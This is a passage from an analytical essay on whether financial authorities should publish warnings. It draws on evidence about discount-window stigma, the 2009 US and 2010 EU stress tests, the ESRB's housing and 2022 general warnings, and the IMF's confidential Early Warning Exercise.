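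Depositors in 1932 also had more to fear than most depositors today. Butkiewicz points out in a history of the RFC that the United States had no federal deposit insurance yet, and that people lost some or all of their money when a bank failed. A family with an insured account now has little reason to react to such a list. Companies with large uninsured balances still have reason to react, and they can move money much faster than anyone could in 1932. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023.

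Official signals can hurt a bank for a long time even when they contain mistakes. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, and the authorities let banks reopen in stages as they judged each one sound. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that banks allowed to reopen quickly gained deposits faster than comparable or even stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. The stigma of reopening late lasted for a decade. It moved money between banks and between communities, but had no measurable effect on how fast those communities recovered from the Depression. A large loss for one bank, measured by comparing its deposits with another's, can therefore be a small loss for the economy.

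### Stigma without published names

Anbil's results suggest that an emergency lender should never reveal its borrowers. The Federal Reserve roughly followed this policy during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when it did not disclose who had used the discount window. The American Economic Association quotes Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, arguing in 2009 that releasing names in real time would have undermined the lending. Banks avoided the window even though the Fed kept borrowers' names secret.

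Carlson and Rose (2017), in *Stigma and the discount window*, explain why. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a bank is healthy, so they treat borrowing from an expensive or inconvenient lender as one sign that it is weak. If healthy banks avoid that lender so as not to look weak, the remaining borrowers are mostly banks with no alternative, and the sign becomes accurate. In 1932 a newspaper set this process off, but it can also start when banks merely believe that somebody might find out about their borrowing.

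In 2007 it was reasonable to believe that a bank's emergency borrowing would become known. The *Financial Times* reported Deutsche Bank's use of the Federal Reserve's discount window one business day later. The BBC revealed that the British mortgage lender Northern Rock had received money from the Bank of England, and an official report later judged that this leak had been instrumental in the bank's demise. The Federal Reserve published weekly lending totals for each of its districts, so a sudden jump in a district with few large banks made it easier to guess which one had borrowed.

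Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011) put a price on this fear in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began auctioning loans through its new Term Auction Facility. Banks that could borrow from the discount window could also bid in the auctions, using the same collateral. But they approached the Federal Reserve as a group and received the money only after a delay, so that taking part would not look like an emergency. Every winner paid the lowest rate that the Federal Reserve accepted.

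Suppose the discount window charges 2.5%. A bank that bids 2.5% in the auction either wins and pays no more than that, or loses and borrows at the window for 2.5%. If it bids 2.9%, it may pay 2.7% for money it could have had for 2.5%. The window's other terms were at least as good, and banks could repay window loans early but not auction loans. A bank that cared only about cost would therefore never bid above the window's rate.

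Armantier and his co-authors looked at 21 auctions between December 2007 and September 2008, in which 185 banks took part, and found that 56% of the bids exceeded the window's rate. Isolated errors can't explain this, since 38 banks bid above that rate in every auction they entered. The bids above the window's rate exceeded it by an average of 44 basis points, or 0.44 percentage points, and by 143 after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Banks paid similar premiums in two private markets for secured short-term loans.

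| Alternative to the discount window | Average premium, whole period | Premium just after Lehman's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve auctions | 44 basis points | 143 basis points |
| Asset-backed commercial paper | 42 basis points | 117 basis points |
| Repo market | 46 basis points | 117 basis points |

These are minimum estimates, because a bank that paid 44 basis points extra might have been willing to pay more. The dollar figures need more caution. Armantier and colleagues put the extra interest at $172 million per auction, but their formula multiplies the loan amount by the difference in annual rates without adjusting for the loans' 28-day term. The banks probably paid about one-thirteenth of that, or $13 million. This doesn't affect the premiums, which still show that banks paid to avoid a confidential lender.

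Banks outside New York, which were easier to identify from the district totals, more often bid above the discount window's rate in the auctions, which fits the idea that they feared detection. Secrecy probably still reduces stigma, as banks' flight from the RFC suggests, but it can't eliminate stigma while markets look for clues and officials or journalists occasionally supply them. Hu and Zhang (2018), in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*, built a model to explain why the auctions attracted banks that shunned the window, although both had the same borrowing requirements. The design of a lending program may matter as much as its confidentiality.

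### What newer studies of stigma changed

Since 2010, American law has required the Federal Reserve to name discount-window borrowers two years after they borrow. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve stopped publishing lending totals for each district, and the largest American banks announced that they had borrowed from the window to make doing so look normal. In *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (2024, revised March 2026), Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar tested whether these changes had reduced the stigma of borrowing from the window. They used records of individual loans from 2014 to 2024 to look for banks that borrowed overnight from other banks at rates above the window's.

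They found that stigma had survived. It appeared eight months before the banking turmoil of March 2023 and had faded little a year after it. Banks that paid to avoid the discount window were more than three times as likely to fail as other banks, while those that used it were less likely to fail than a typical bank. Markets may therefore have mistaken a sign of relative strength for a sign of weakness. *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?* (Armantier and Holt, 2024) also found, in a laboratory experiment, that stigma is hard to remove once a lending facility has acquired it.

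Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, disputes how much these results mean. In *Stigma and the Discount Window* (2026), he argues that a bank might sensibly pay more for an overnight loan from another bank because, unlike a discount-window loan, it needs no collateral. He also notes that in the year after the turmoil only 1.6% of overnight borrowing between banks cost more than the window, although the figure for banks with less than $50 billion in assets was 48.6%. The objection about collateral is weaker than it looks, because during the turmoil the banks that paid above the window's rate already had enough collateral at the Federal Reserve to borrow about three-quarters of that money there.

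Scott's better argument is that nobody has shown that stigma stops a bank from borrowing when its survival depends on it. Silicon Valley Bank tried to use the discount window before it failed, but operational problems and collateral rules hindered it. Other banks' borrowing rose from $4.6 billion to $152 billion within a week. A bank that pays an extra 0.44% to avoid embarrassment wouldn't necessarily choose to fail for the same reason. The evidence supports the claim that banks will pay to stay anonymous, but it doesn't yet show how many have failed because they wanted anonymity.

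### Two published stress tests

A stress test estimates whether a bank would still have enough capital after a severe recession. An authority that publishes the results names weak banks deliberately and gives a figure for how weak each one is.

According to Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Fed's research blog, investors in early 2009 didn't know what certain assets were worth, which banks held them or how the government would treat banks that lacked capital. In February the Treasury announced a test of the nineteen largest American bank holding companies. Supervisors published the results for each bank in May. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

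By then the Treasury had promised to provide capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise it from private investors, and Congress had approved money for bank rescues. Creditors who read that their bank was short of capital therefore also knew where the capital would come from. Nearly all the banks with a shortfall raised the money without further government help.

In *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino measured how bank shares reacted using abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that market-wide movement doesn't explain. Investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would have a capital gap, but they learned from its size. Banks with larger gaps than expected had worse returns. The study concludes that the test helped quell the panic by producing this information.

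The share prices support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. Abnormal returns exclude market-wide movements, so a test that calmed all investors would hardly show up in them. The recession was also easing by May 2009, and other rescue programmes were already running. Heitz and Wheeler note that studies of later American and European tests reached mixed results on how much investors learned. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner used a method that can also detect large reactions in opposite directions, which would cancel out in an average. They found that the Federal Reserve's tests gave information about both the tested banks and the banking industry.

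European supervisors published a test of 91 banks in July 2010. Only seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Investors were mainly worried that governments such as Greece's might default, but the test counted losses only on the government bonds that banks held for trading. It ignored the much larger holdings that banks planned to keep until the bonds matured. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. In November, Ireland had to ask the EU and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, mostly because of its banks. The following March, its central bank reported that four lenders, including Allied Irish and Bank of Ireland, needed another €24 billion, almost seven times the shortfall the 2010 test had found across all 91 banks. Some of the difference came from tougher assumptions and a worse economy.

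| | United States, May 2009 | European Union, July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 |
| Total shortfall | About $75 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Who would fill the gap | US Treasury, if private investors did not | National governments, some of them in financial trouble themselves |

Most of the banks in the European test also disclosed which governments' bonds they held, so analysts could repeat the calculation with harsher assumptions. These disclosures were arguably more useful to analysts than the list of passes and fails.

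### Why the money matters

The contrast fits the theory of Faria-e-Castro and colleagues that a government able to pay for guarantees can risk disclosing more. The US Treasury could afford to cover a $75 billion shortfall, so it was safer to reveal one. A European government with little money had reason to prefer a test that found only small shortfalls, since a large one would have frightened creditors who had no assurance that anyone could cover it.

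Ireland also shows that promising a backstop isn't enough. In 2008 its government guaranteed most of its banks' debts, and the cost helped to push the state into needing a rescue. When a guarantee is large compared with the country's economy, accurate disclosure about a bank can damage the guarantor too.

Two tests can't prove the theory, however. The American one was harsher and more detailed, dealt with one government, and came out as the economy was beginning to recover. Europe's came out early in a government debt crisis. A European test with a common fund behind it might still have failed to convince anyone if it had ignored most government bonds, and a tough American test without the Treasury's promise might have caused a run.

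Some economists doubt that full disclosure is wise even for a rich state. Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, accept that publishing results can discipline banks, but they list several drawbacks. A bank that knows it will receive a public grade may choose assets that look good in the test over ones that suit its business. If many banks do this, they end up with similar assets and the same weaknesses. Investors may also rely on the official grade instead of doing their own research. Supervisors, who learn about banks partly from market prices, would then learn less. Creditors might also give the grade too much weight because they expect others to do so, as in Morris and Shin's model.

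Goldstein and Sapra also worry that disclosure can stop banks from insuring each other. Suppose exactly one of two banks will lose 10, and each has a 50% chance of being the one. Before they know which, both gain from agreeing to split the loss, so that each loses 5 for certain. If a supervisor names the losing bank before they sign, the other has no reason to agree. Both banks therefore have better prospects at the outset if the supervisor will not name the loser, even though the announcement would be accurate.

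This harm depends on timing. Banks can insure each other only against losses that aren't yet known, so publishing in calm times may destroy more of this insurance than publishing in a crisis, when banks have already stopped trusting each other. The American test took place in such a crisis, so its success is weaker evidence for publishing detailed results every year, as the Federal Reserve later began to do.

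### When the warning names no bank

Most of this evidence comes from comparing banks with one another, so it doesn't directly apply to a general warning. If Trimble's first list had frightened every depositor in America equally, Anbil would have found no difference between listed and unlisted banks. An authority can use her estimate to judge roughly how much being listed harms a bank, but the ESRB can't use it to predict how much money might leave all banks after a warning about the whole system.

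The two kinds of withdrawal also differ in where the money can go. In 1932 a worried customer could move her savings from a named bank to one across the street. After a general warning, she doesn't know which bank would be safer, so if she acts she may hold cash, buy government bonds or send her money abroad. She is probably less likely to act at all, because the warning doesn't name her bank. But if many people do act, the banking system loses the money, whereas after the late reopenings of 1933 an authority could take comfort that other banks had gained it.

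Banks may face little stigma for raising money when they all share the same danger. Carlson and Rose show that discount-window borrowing surged after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and rose after the north-eastern blackout of August 2003. Everyone knew why banks needed money, so borrowing didn't suggest that a bank was weak. A general warning could help similarly. If the ESRB has told all banks to prepare for losses, a bank that raises capital the following month need not look weak.

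This works only if people believe that the trouble is shared. In 2007 funding markets dried up for banks in general, yet stigma grew, because some banks had far more bad mortgages than others and outsiders couldn't tell which. Armantier and his co-authors also found no sign that a bank became less reluctant to use the window after similar banks had done so. In the 2017 version of Anbil's study, by contrast, the arrival of new names helped the banks already on the lists. Given these mixed findings, it would be rash to assume that a bank is protected when others are in the same position.

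Readers can also work out the names themselves. Morgan and his colleagues found that investors had mostly identified the banks with capital gaps before the American supervisors named them. If a warning says that offices are overvalued, creditors can look up which banks have lent most to office owners and withdraw from those. These banks would suffer some of the same stigma as the banks on Trimble's lists. They would also have no official figure for their shortfall and no promise that the Treasury would cover it, both of which the American test gave weak banks in 2009.

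## Warnings given only to officials, or to officials first

Unlike the RFC in 1932, the ESRB controls when its documents are published. It used staged disclosure for its housing warnings, telling governments, which could act on them, two or three months before it told the public. The ESRB's *Warnings* page lists most of the dates.

| Warning | Adopted | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
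| Housing, eight countries | 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | 67 |
| Housing, five countries | 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | 88 |
| Housing, five countries | 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | 71 |
| General warning about the EU financial system | 22 September 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 7 |
| Cyber risks from frontier AI models | 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 12 |

The page could mislead a reader about the 2021 round. The warnings came out in February 2022, but the page puts the December date beside them and mentions 11 February only for the replies. The ESRB (2022) said in a press release that it had published the warnings that day, together with recommendations to Austria and Germany. Reuters' *Germany and Austria told to curb boom in home prices* (2022) noted that the recommendations dated from early December.

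The delay gives the addressee time to reply. In the housing rounds, the ESRB asked governments to respond and published the responses it received. If it tells a finance minister that households in her country owe too much, journalists can read the criticism and her answer on the same day. She has also had two months to prepare a measure, so lenders who read the warning may learn at the same time that she is dealing with the problem. Some of the delay may also come from the duty to inform the Council first, which sometimes slowed the process, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2014).

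The ESRB's page lists no response period for the warnings of 2022 and 2026. Both went to the EU as a whole, so no single government needed time to defend itself. The housing warnings also concerned what the ESRB calls medium-term vulnerabilities, and an 88-day delay matters less for a danger that builds over years. The delay still puts some people at a disadvantage. A family in Bratislava that took out a large mortgage in January 2022 could not know that the ESRB had already warned the Slovak government about the country's housing market.

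### What governments did after the housing warnings

Austria and Germany provide the best evidence for warning governments before the public. The ESRB had publicly warned Austria in 2016 and Germany in 2019, and in December 2021 it sent each a recommendation. Both governments announced new measures before the ESRB published the recommendations in February 2022, so a government can act on a document that the public hasn't seen. But ministers in both countries had good reason to expect publication, since the ESRB had published its earlier housing warnings. A recommendation also requires an answer. The two cases don't show that either government would have acted if it had expected the document to stay secret.

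The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by four senior members of its own bodies, reports that all 18 countries that received a housing warning then tightened their rules. Most made banks hold more capital or put limits on borrowers. The ESRB later judged these measures adequate in eight countries and inadequate in ten. The 2016 round of warnings had the worst results, and seven of its eight countries, all except the United Kingdom, later received a recommendation about the same problem. In early 2022 the ESRB found that Finland and the Netherlands had only partially complied with recommendations from 2019.

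These results come from the ESRB's assessment of its own work, and some of the 18 countries might have tightened their rules anyway as house prices rose. We also can't judge from them whether a permanently secret warning would have done better or worse, because the ESRB published all 18.

### Has the ESRB ever kept a warning secret?

Outsiders cannot know how many secret warnings there have been. The published record suggests few or none, but the people who wrote it had to keep any such warnings secret.

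By August 2014 the ESRB had published seven recommendations and no warnings, according to a review by European Commission staff that month. The staff added in a footnote that the review "will obviously not mention or discuss any confidential warning or recommendation, if any". The Commission sits on the Board, so it would have known whether any existed. A few lines later, the staff wrote that the ESRB "has issued solely recommendations", but given the footnote, this is not reliable evidence that there were no secret warnings.

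The ESRB's 2024 review is better evidence. It says that the ESRB has issued four warnings, and lists the three housing rounds and the general warning of 2022. Its four authors included a vice-chair of the ESRB and the vice-president of the ECB, who would have known of any others. They did not write "four public warnings", but if a secret warning had existed, adding the word "public" might have given it away.

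Other sources can't settle the question either. Because of the secrecy rules, the lack of any mention in the ESRB's annual reports or its public hearings in the European Parliament would prove nothing. Anyone can ask an EU body for documents, but an April 2026 copy of the ESRB's page on AsktheEU, a website for making such requests, lists no successful requests. That copy may be incomplete, and it wouldn't include requests sent directly to the ESRB.

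The ESRB may have had little use for secret warnings. A formal warning has to go through the General Board, which brings together 78 institutions, and the European Commission's *Effect Analysis* (2017) noted that the ESRB's size may deter confidential discussions. A letter or a phone call involves far fewer people. In 2014 Commission staff reported that the ESRB already used letters to influence people, and in 2017 they expected that a stronger head of its secretariat might rely more on informal contact and less on formal warnings. The ECB also wanted the ESRB to be able to point out some risks early without a formal warning, according to Parltrack's *Macro-prudential oversight of the financial system*, a record of the law's passage and later reviews. If officials raise their most delicate concerns informally, even a complete list of secret warnings would not include them.

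The ESRB published no official warnings before 2016, but it did speak publicly about systemic risks. In September 2011 it described the euro area's debt crisis as a threat to systemic stability, and in a December statement carried by the news agency MNI (2011), it said conditions had got worse.

Secret warnings would also conflict with the colour code that the law requires the ESRB to develop. Suppose the published colour is yellow and the Board secretly warns a government of a severe danger. Changing the colour to red would reveal that something has happened, but leaving it at yellow would mislead everyone who relies on the code. Commission staff pointed out this inconsistency in 2014, and added that people could accuse the ESRB of having misled them if the danger materialised.

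### The Early Warning Exercise

More is known about another secret warning system, because its existence is public and a researcher has interviewed officials about it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's economies and lends to countries in trouble, failed to highlight the weaknesses behind the crisis of 2007–08. The G20 group of large economies then asked for an Early Warning Exercise. The IMF has run it twice a year since 2009 with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The exercise covers tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great damage. According to the IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010), it should identify the most relevant of these risks, show how officials could recognise them as they emerged, and specify what policies would then have to change.

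*The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson, 2014) describes how the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) prepare their Early Warning Exercise. At the IMF, a group from several departments draws up possible topics after talking to market participants and academics. The IMF's second-in-command helps make the final choice and gives the presentation. The draft does not go through the IMF's usual internal review, and the group often makes important choices late to keep the material current. The FSB prepares its own presentation, with more emphasis on financial regulation.

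The audience is the International Monetary and Financial Committee, the finance ministers and central bank governors who guide the IMF's work. Each member may bring only one other person, but with staff and guests there are about 80 people in the room. Only designated lead speakers see documents in advance. Nobody takes formal minutes or reports on the discussion. The FSB later sends its slides to its members, while the IMF keeps its slides confidential.

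The organisers want ministers to speak freely, which they might not do if their words could appear in the press. They also fear that a public warning might cause the trouble it describes. GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope* reports that the French central banker Jean-Pierre Landau shared this fear, and that Jonathan Ostry, who was leading the exercise at the IMF, agreed that it was a real concern.

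Robinson wrote his paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which examines the Fund's work, but the conclusions are his own. Attendees generally praised the exercise, and almost all the country officials he asked said their ministers and governors were keen to go. Most of them valued the chance to talk with colleagues more than the warnings themselves.

Robinson found much less evidence that anyone acted on what they heard. The exercise had taken place about ten times by the end of 2013, and very few officials could name a policy it had directly influenced. He gives two examples of follow-up: a central bank governor asked his staff what one of the risks meant for their country, and a finance minister used an idea from the exercise in a speech. IMF staff believed the exercise had changed how some policymakers thought, which would be hard to trace in interviews. The staff treated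 each session as a separate event and made little attempt to follow it up.

Part of the problem was that the warnings didn't reach the officials who would have had to act on them. Ministers told their staff little about the meeting, even when they had attended it. Many IMF members share a representative on the committee, and that person didn't always brief the other countries in the group. The IMF's Executive Board gets an oral briefing about a week before the meeting, but senior officials in one major country didn't know that this briefing existed.

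The IMF Independent Evaluation Office was more positive in the foreword to its 2019 report on financial surveillance, describing the exercise as widely considered a leading source of analysis. The same sentence gives equal praise to the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which the IMF publishes. A good reputation also doesn't show that ministers act differently after a session, which was the weakness Robinson had found.

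### Frankness, panic and stigma

The strongest argument for secrecy is probably CEP's point that it lets analysts be frank. Another confidential IMF exercise offers a little support. Twice a year, IMF staff rate how vulnerable each country is, starting from a statistical model that the staff who cover the country can overrule. In summer 2013, those staff agreed with the model for two-thirds of 145 countries. For the rest, they raised the rating about as often as they lowered it. This suggests that they weren't generally softening ratings to protect the governments they have to work with, although nobody knows what they would have done if the IMF had published the ratings.

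But secrecy doesn't guarantee frankness. Robinson heard that ministers were sometimes uncomfortable discussing risks even in the closed session, and that some became defensive. In a 2013 survey, fewer than 20% of the IMF's junior professional staff agreed that employees could challenge the traditional way of doing things, compared with 58% of the most senior group. Junior staff do much of the analysis, so if they keep an unwelcome idea from their managers, it won't reach ministers even if the meeting is confidential.

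The evidence on panic is thinner. Landau and Ostry were describing a reaction they feared, and a warning that contains nothing new is unlikely to cause panic. Robinson thought much of the material in the Early Warning Exercise wasn't especially confidential and that people outside the IMF were often already discussing the same issues. He concluded that the IMF could publish the main points with little risk of upsetting markets or discouraging ministers from talking.

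By contrast, he advised keeping the country ratings internal so that the exercise remained purely technical. Publishing them could also stigmatise individual countries. For low-income countries, the IMF publishes results for regions and groups, but not each country's rating.

Some of the IMF's secrecy achieves very little. Its staff keep a confidential list of the main global risks and use it when they write reports on individual countries. The IMF publishes those reports, and most contain a table of risks, so readers can reconstruct the substance of the list by comparing the tables.

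### Quality, pressure and the missing record

A warning that few people see gets little criticism. Outside economists who never read what the IMF told ministers can't point out that it has misunderstood a market, and in this case the Fund's own reviewers don't check the draft either. Secrecy can also make a warning less persuasive to those who hear it. Many country officials told Robinson that the IMF's models were a "black box", and he thought this reduced the models' influence on policy.

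Robinson suggests that more openness might have helped before mid-2013, when markets in emerging economies became volatile as investors anticipated the end of very loose monetary policy in rich countries. In a report published in 2011, the IMF had said there was little evidence that this policy had caused the surge of money into those economies. In 2013 its main reports were inconsistent with one another and with other IMF exercises on an important point about these risks. If the IMF had published more of its work on unlikely dangers, outsiders could have seen the inconsistency and asked about it, though it is impossible to say whether anyone would have prepared better.

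Publication also changes what a minister stands to lose by doing nothing. Suppose she can prevent a housing crisis by limiting mortgages, but would lose 3 units of political support by doing so. If she doesn't act, there is a 10% chance of a crisis, which would lose her 10 units, or 40 if voters knew she had ignored a warning. If the warning stays secret, she loses an average of 1 unit by doing nothing, which is less than she would lose by acting, so she does nothing. If it becomes public, she loses an average of 4 by doing nothing, so she acts. She would also act on an unpublished warning if she thought it at least two-thirds likely to come out before voters judged her. This could explain why Austria and Germany acted before publication.

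Comparing the ESRB's housing warnings with the Early Warning Exercise suggests the same conclusion. All 18 countries that the ESRB publicly warned took some action, while Robinson found few effects from the exercise's closed sessions. But the comparison isn't fair, because each housing warning went to one government about a specific problem it had the power to address, while ministers at the Early Warning Exercise hear about dangers to the world economy that none of them can remove alone.

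Publicity has limits. The ESRB remains relatively unknown to European citizens, according to its 2024 review, so most of the pressure must come from journalists, economists and opposition politicians. The review also mentions that a national authority facing political obstacles may welcome a recommendation. A central bank that wants to limit mortgages can quote a published document to a hostile parliament, but it can use a secret one only inside the government.

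The accountability objection to secret warnings is that voters can't judge how officials responded to a warning if they never learn it was given. In the Commission's 2014 review, stakeholders were content with the ESRB's arrangements because these allowed dialogue with the Parliament while keeping sensitive information confidential. But the few members of Parliament who hear about a secret warning can't tell voters. The Early Warning Exercise leaves even less of a record. After a crisis, an IMF official could claim to have warned a minister and the minister could deny it, with no minutes to show who was right.

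The issuer of a secret warning can still keep a record of the response. According to the Danish Systemic Risk Council's *About warnings*, an authority that receives a targeted warning must report to the Council on how it responded. If the warning is confidential, the Council doesn't publish the report. The ESRB's rules don't require such a report after a warning, but they could. The ESRB could then publish the warning and the report together after a few years, much as the Federal Reserve names discount-window borrowers after two. The delay would have to be short enough for the minister concerned to expect to still be in politics when the documents came out.

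## The ESRB's general warning of September 2022

The ESRB's first general warning mostly repeated what the ESRB had already told the public. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the General Board met a month later. The ESRB's statement after the meeting, *The General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board held its 45th regular meeting* (2022), described "a multiplication of tail risk scenarios". Share prices had fallen in an orderly way, but the Board considered the risk of further abrupt falls severe. It was also concerned about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as gas. When that price moves against the holder, the holder may face a margin call, a demand for cash or other collateral to cover the loss. Large swings in energy prices could lead to margin calls that some traders couldn't meet.

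After its June meeting, the Board announced in *The General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board held its 46th regular meeting* (2022) that risks had "increased perceptibly" since March and might amplify one another. According to Agence Europe's *European Supervisory Authorities advise finance sector to prepare for challenges ahead* (2022), the three ESAs published a report with similar advice on 12 September.

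Ten days later the Board set out these concerns in a formal warning, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2022). It cited its press releases of March and June and wrote that the further rise in risk now justified a general warning. The Board thought a recession that winter had become more likely, and it added commercial property and government debt to the dangers described in the press releases.

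| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | ESRB reports a perceptible increase in risks |
| 30 June | ESRB reports a further increase |
| 12 September | ESAs advise banks and supervisors to prepare for a downturn |
| 22 September | ESRB adopts the general warning |
| 23 September | British government announces large tax cuts, and the price of its bonds falls |
| 28 September | Bank of England promises to buy government bonds |
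| 29 September | ESRB publishes the general warning |
| 7 November | The EU's Official Journal prints it |

### The week between adoption and publication

The day after the Board adopted the warning, the British government announced tax cuts it planned to finance by borrowing. Investors sold British government bonds (gilts), and the selling soon led to more selling. The finance blog Naked Capitalism, in *European Systemic Risk Board Issues First Ever "General Warning"* (2022), traced the problem to pension funds that had bought derivatives tied to interest rates.

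Suppose a pension fund owns gilts worth 100 and has used derivatives to take on the risk of another 100. If gilt prices fall by 10%, the derivatives lose 10, and the fund has to find that amount in cash almost at once. It can sell gilts to raise the money, but if many funds do so together, they push the price down further and trigger more margin calls. The Bank of England stopped the spiral on 28 September by promising to buy gilts over the following two weeks.

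The Board had described much of this mechanism before the British budget. In its warning, it wrote that a sharp fall in asset prices could cause large losses, which might make markets more volatile and leave some participants short of cash. It also told investment funds to watch their leverage and clearing houses to monitor derivatives. It did not single out pension funds, and as an EU body it had no authority over British ones. But people who first saw the warning on 29 September could easily have taken it for a reaction to the gilt crisis, or for a hint that EU officials knew of a similar problem in the EU.

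Naked Capitalism found it ironic that the ESRB had taken a week to publish something so grave. The delay was probably routine, because the ESRB had also issued its March and June press releases exactly seven days after the meetings they described. It seems to have kept to its usual timetable even though the gilt market had nearly broken down in the meantime. The law sets no deadline for publication, so the ESRB could have waited for calmer markets. But waiting would also have been risky, because a leak in October would have revealed that the ESRB had withheld a warning about falling asset prices during a bond market crisis.

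### An alarming text and a quiet press release

The ESRB announced the warning in a press release headed *The General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board held its 47th regular meeting* (2022), which differs from the March and June headings only in its number and date. The press release doesn't contain the word "severe" or mention that this was the ESRB's first general warning. Its later paragraphs cover two forthcoming reports, one on bank capital requirements and carbon emissions. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, was just as restrained in *ESRB warns about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system* (2022), a three-sentence notice posted the same day.

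In its warning, the ESRB identified three "severe systemic risks": households and companies might struggle to pay their debts as energy prices and interest rates rose, asset prices might fall sharply, and banks might suffer losses and lower profits in a weaker economy. It also listed four "elevated" risks, concerning housing, commercial property, cyber incidents and government debt. It warned that these risks could occur at the same time and make each other worse, and it called for "a decisive policy response".

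A footnote in the ESRB's *Annual Report 2022* explains that the ESRB sorts risks into systemic, elevated systemic and severe systemic. The grade depends on both the probability of an event and the damage it would do, so the ESRB can call a risk severe without expecting it to happen. The warning doesn't include this explanation, so a reader who took "severe" in its everyday sense could reasonably have been more worried than the Board was.

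The Board also included some reassurance. It opened by noting that the EU's financial system had "proved to be resilient so far", and later called the banking sector as a whole well capitalised. It asked authorities and firms to "continue" preparing, which suggests that they had already started. These phrases would have comforted an economist more than a nervous saver, since the system's resilience might not last and the saver's own bank could be weak even if the sector as a whole was well capitalised.

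In its milder statements in March and June, the Board had mentioned that higher interest rates could help banks by raising what they earn on loans, although other effects might cancel the gain. The warning left this out and discussed only what would hurt banks' profits. Banks went on to earn more in 2022 than in 2021, mainly because of interest income.

Journalists removed most of the remaining qualifications. EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning* (2022) opens with the ESRB warning of "a full-blown financial crisis", though the word "crisis" doesn't appear in the warning. Naked Capitalism went further in a section headed "Crisis Already Here", reasoning that central bankers never admit to a crisis until the damage has begun. Careful drafting can do little to reassure readers who believe this, since they would take milder wording as a sign that officials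 were hiding something.

### No names and few instructions

Of the four things a warning can reveal, the Board was most open about the existence of the risks and how they would cause harm. Its explanations created almost no information hazard, as is usual in finance.

The Board was much vaguer about who carried the risks. It mentioned energy-intensive businesses, indebted households, "some credit institutions" and "several Member States" with high public debt, but named no bank or country as the weak point. Readers could fill in the names, and the day after publication Naked Capitalism was discussing Deutsche Bank, the bad loans that Italian banks had sold to investors with state guarantees, and the public debts of Italy, Greece, France and Belgium. These worries were familiar, so the warning probably didn't create much new stigma, though it did give people an official document to link them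 to.

The Board's advice was broad enough to suit almost any authority. It wanted banks to make realistic provisions (money set aside for loans that may go bad), assume severe but plausible stress when planning their capital, and prepare for a shortage of cash. It wanted national authorities to preserve or build up capital buffers, the extra capital that banks can use to absorb losses, but also to take account of local conditions so as not to deepen a recession. An authority could therefore claim to have followed the warning whether it raised its buffer or left it alone. The Board was most specific about clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives and collect collateral. It wanted authorities to help energy firms that were short of cash without relaxing the safety rules for clearing.

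Timing also limited the advice. Banks in the EU normally get up to a year to comply with a higher countercyclical buffer, which authorities raise in good times and release in bad ones. A finance ministry that responded to the warning immediately would therefore have strengthened its banks for the autumn of 2023, but the Board was most worried about the coming winter. The advice to keep existing buffers and plan for cash shortages was more useful in the short run because banks could follow it the next day.

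Much of this advice was for private firms, which the ESRB cannot formally address. If the Board had kept the warning secret, the secrecy rules might have stopped supervisors from passing the advice on. Publishing it was the simplest way to reach the firms that were supposed to make the provisions and plans. This is a better reason to publish a general warning than the usual one, that publication puts pressure on governments.

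### The advice before the warning

Someone did object beforehand. EUobserver reported in a headline that EU officials "were warned of risk" over issuing the warning. The exclusive is behind a paywall, and its free opening identifies neither the adviser nor the risk. No official document containing the advice appears to be public. It is therefore unclear whether the adviser predicted a panic, or whether the objection was to publishing the warning or to adopting it.

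Publication needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so the outcome shows only that any objection failed to persuade enough of the Board to block it. How members voted and what they said remain confidential. Four years later, the advice could hardly disturb any market, and releasing it would help settle whether officials who oppose publicity have evidence of a particular danger or just a general unease.

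### Looking for a panic

If the warning had frightened creditors, bank shares would probably have fallen and banks would have had to pay more to borrow. Sovereign spreads, the extra interest that other governments pay compared with Germany, would probably have widened. A general panic should also have pushed up the ECB's Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress, which combines signs of strain from several financial markets and gives more weight to strain that appears in many of them at once.

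The ESRB's *Annual Report 2022* offers some evidence against a large and lasting panic. Share prices recovered some of their losses from October onward. At the end of the year, EU banks held on average about 165% of the liquid assets that regulators think they need to get through a month of heavy withdrawals. Banks had raised the interest they paid on deposits much more slowly than the interest they charged on loans. If depositors had been leaving in large numbers, banks would have had a strong reason to offer them more.

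All these measures are too slow to show a plunge in bank shares on 29 September if the shares had recovered within a fortnight. The evidence on sovereign spreads has the same weakness. The ECB (2022) presented a chart that November that grouped together changes in spreads between 21 July and 8 November, which included ten weeks before the warning was published and less than six after.

The ECB started that period on 21 July because that day it announced the Transmission Protection Instrument, a backstop that lets it buy the bonds of a euro-area government whose borrowing costs rise for no good economic reason. So when investors read in September that several governments had dangerous debts, they already knew that the ECB, which has unlimited euros, might buy those governments' bonds. If spreads stayed stable after the warning, the backstop may be the reason.

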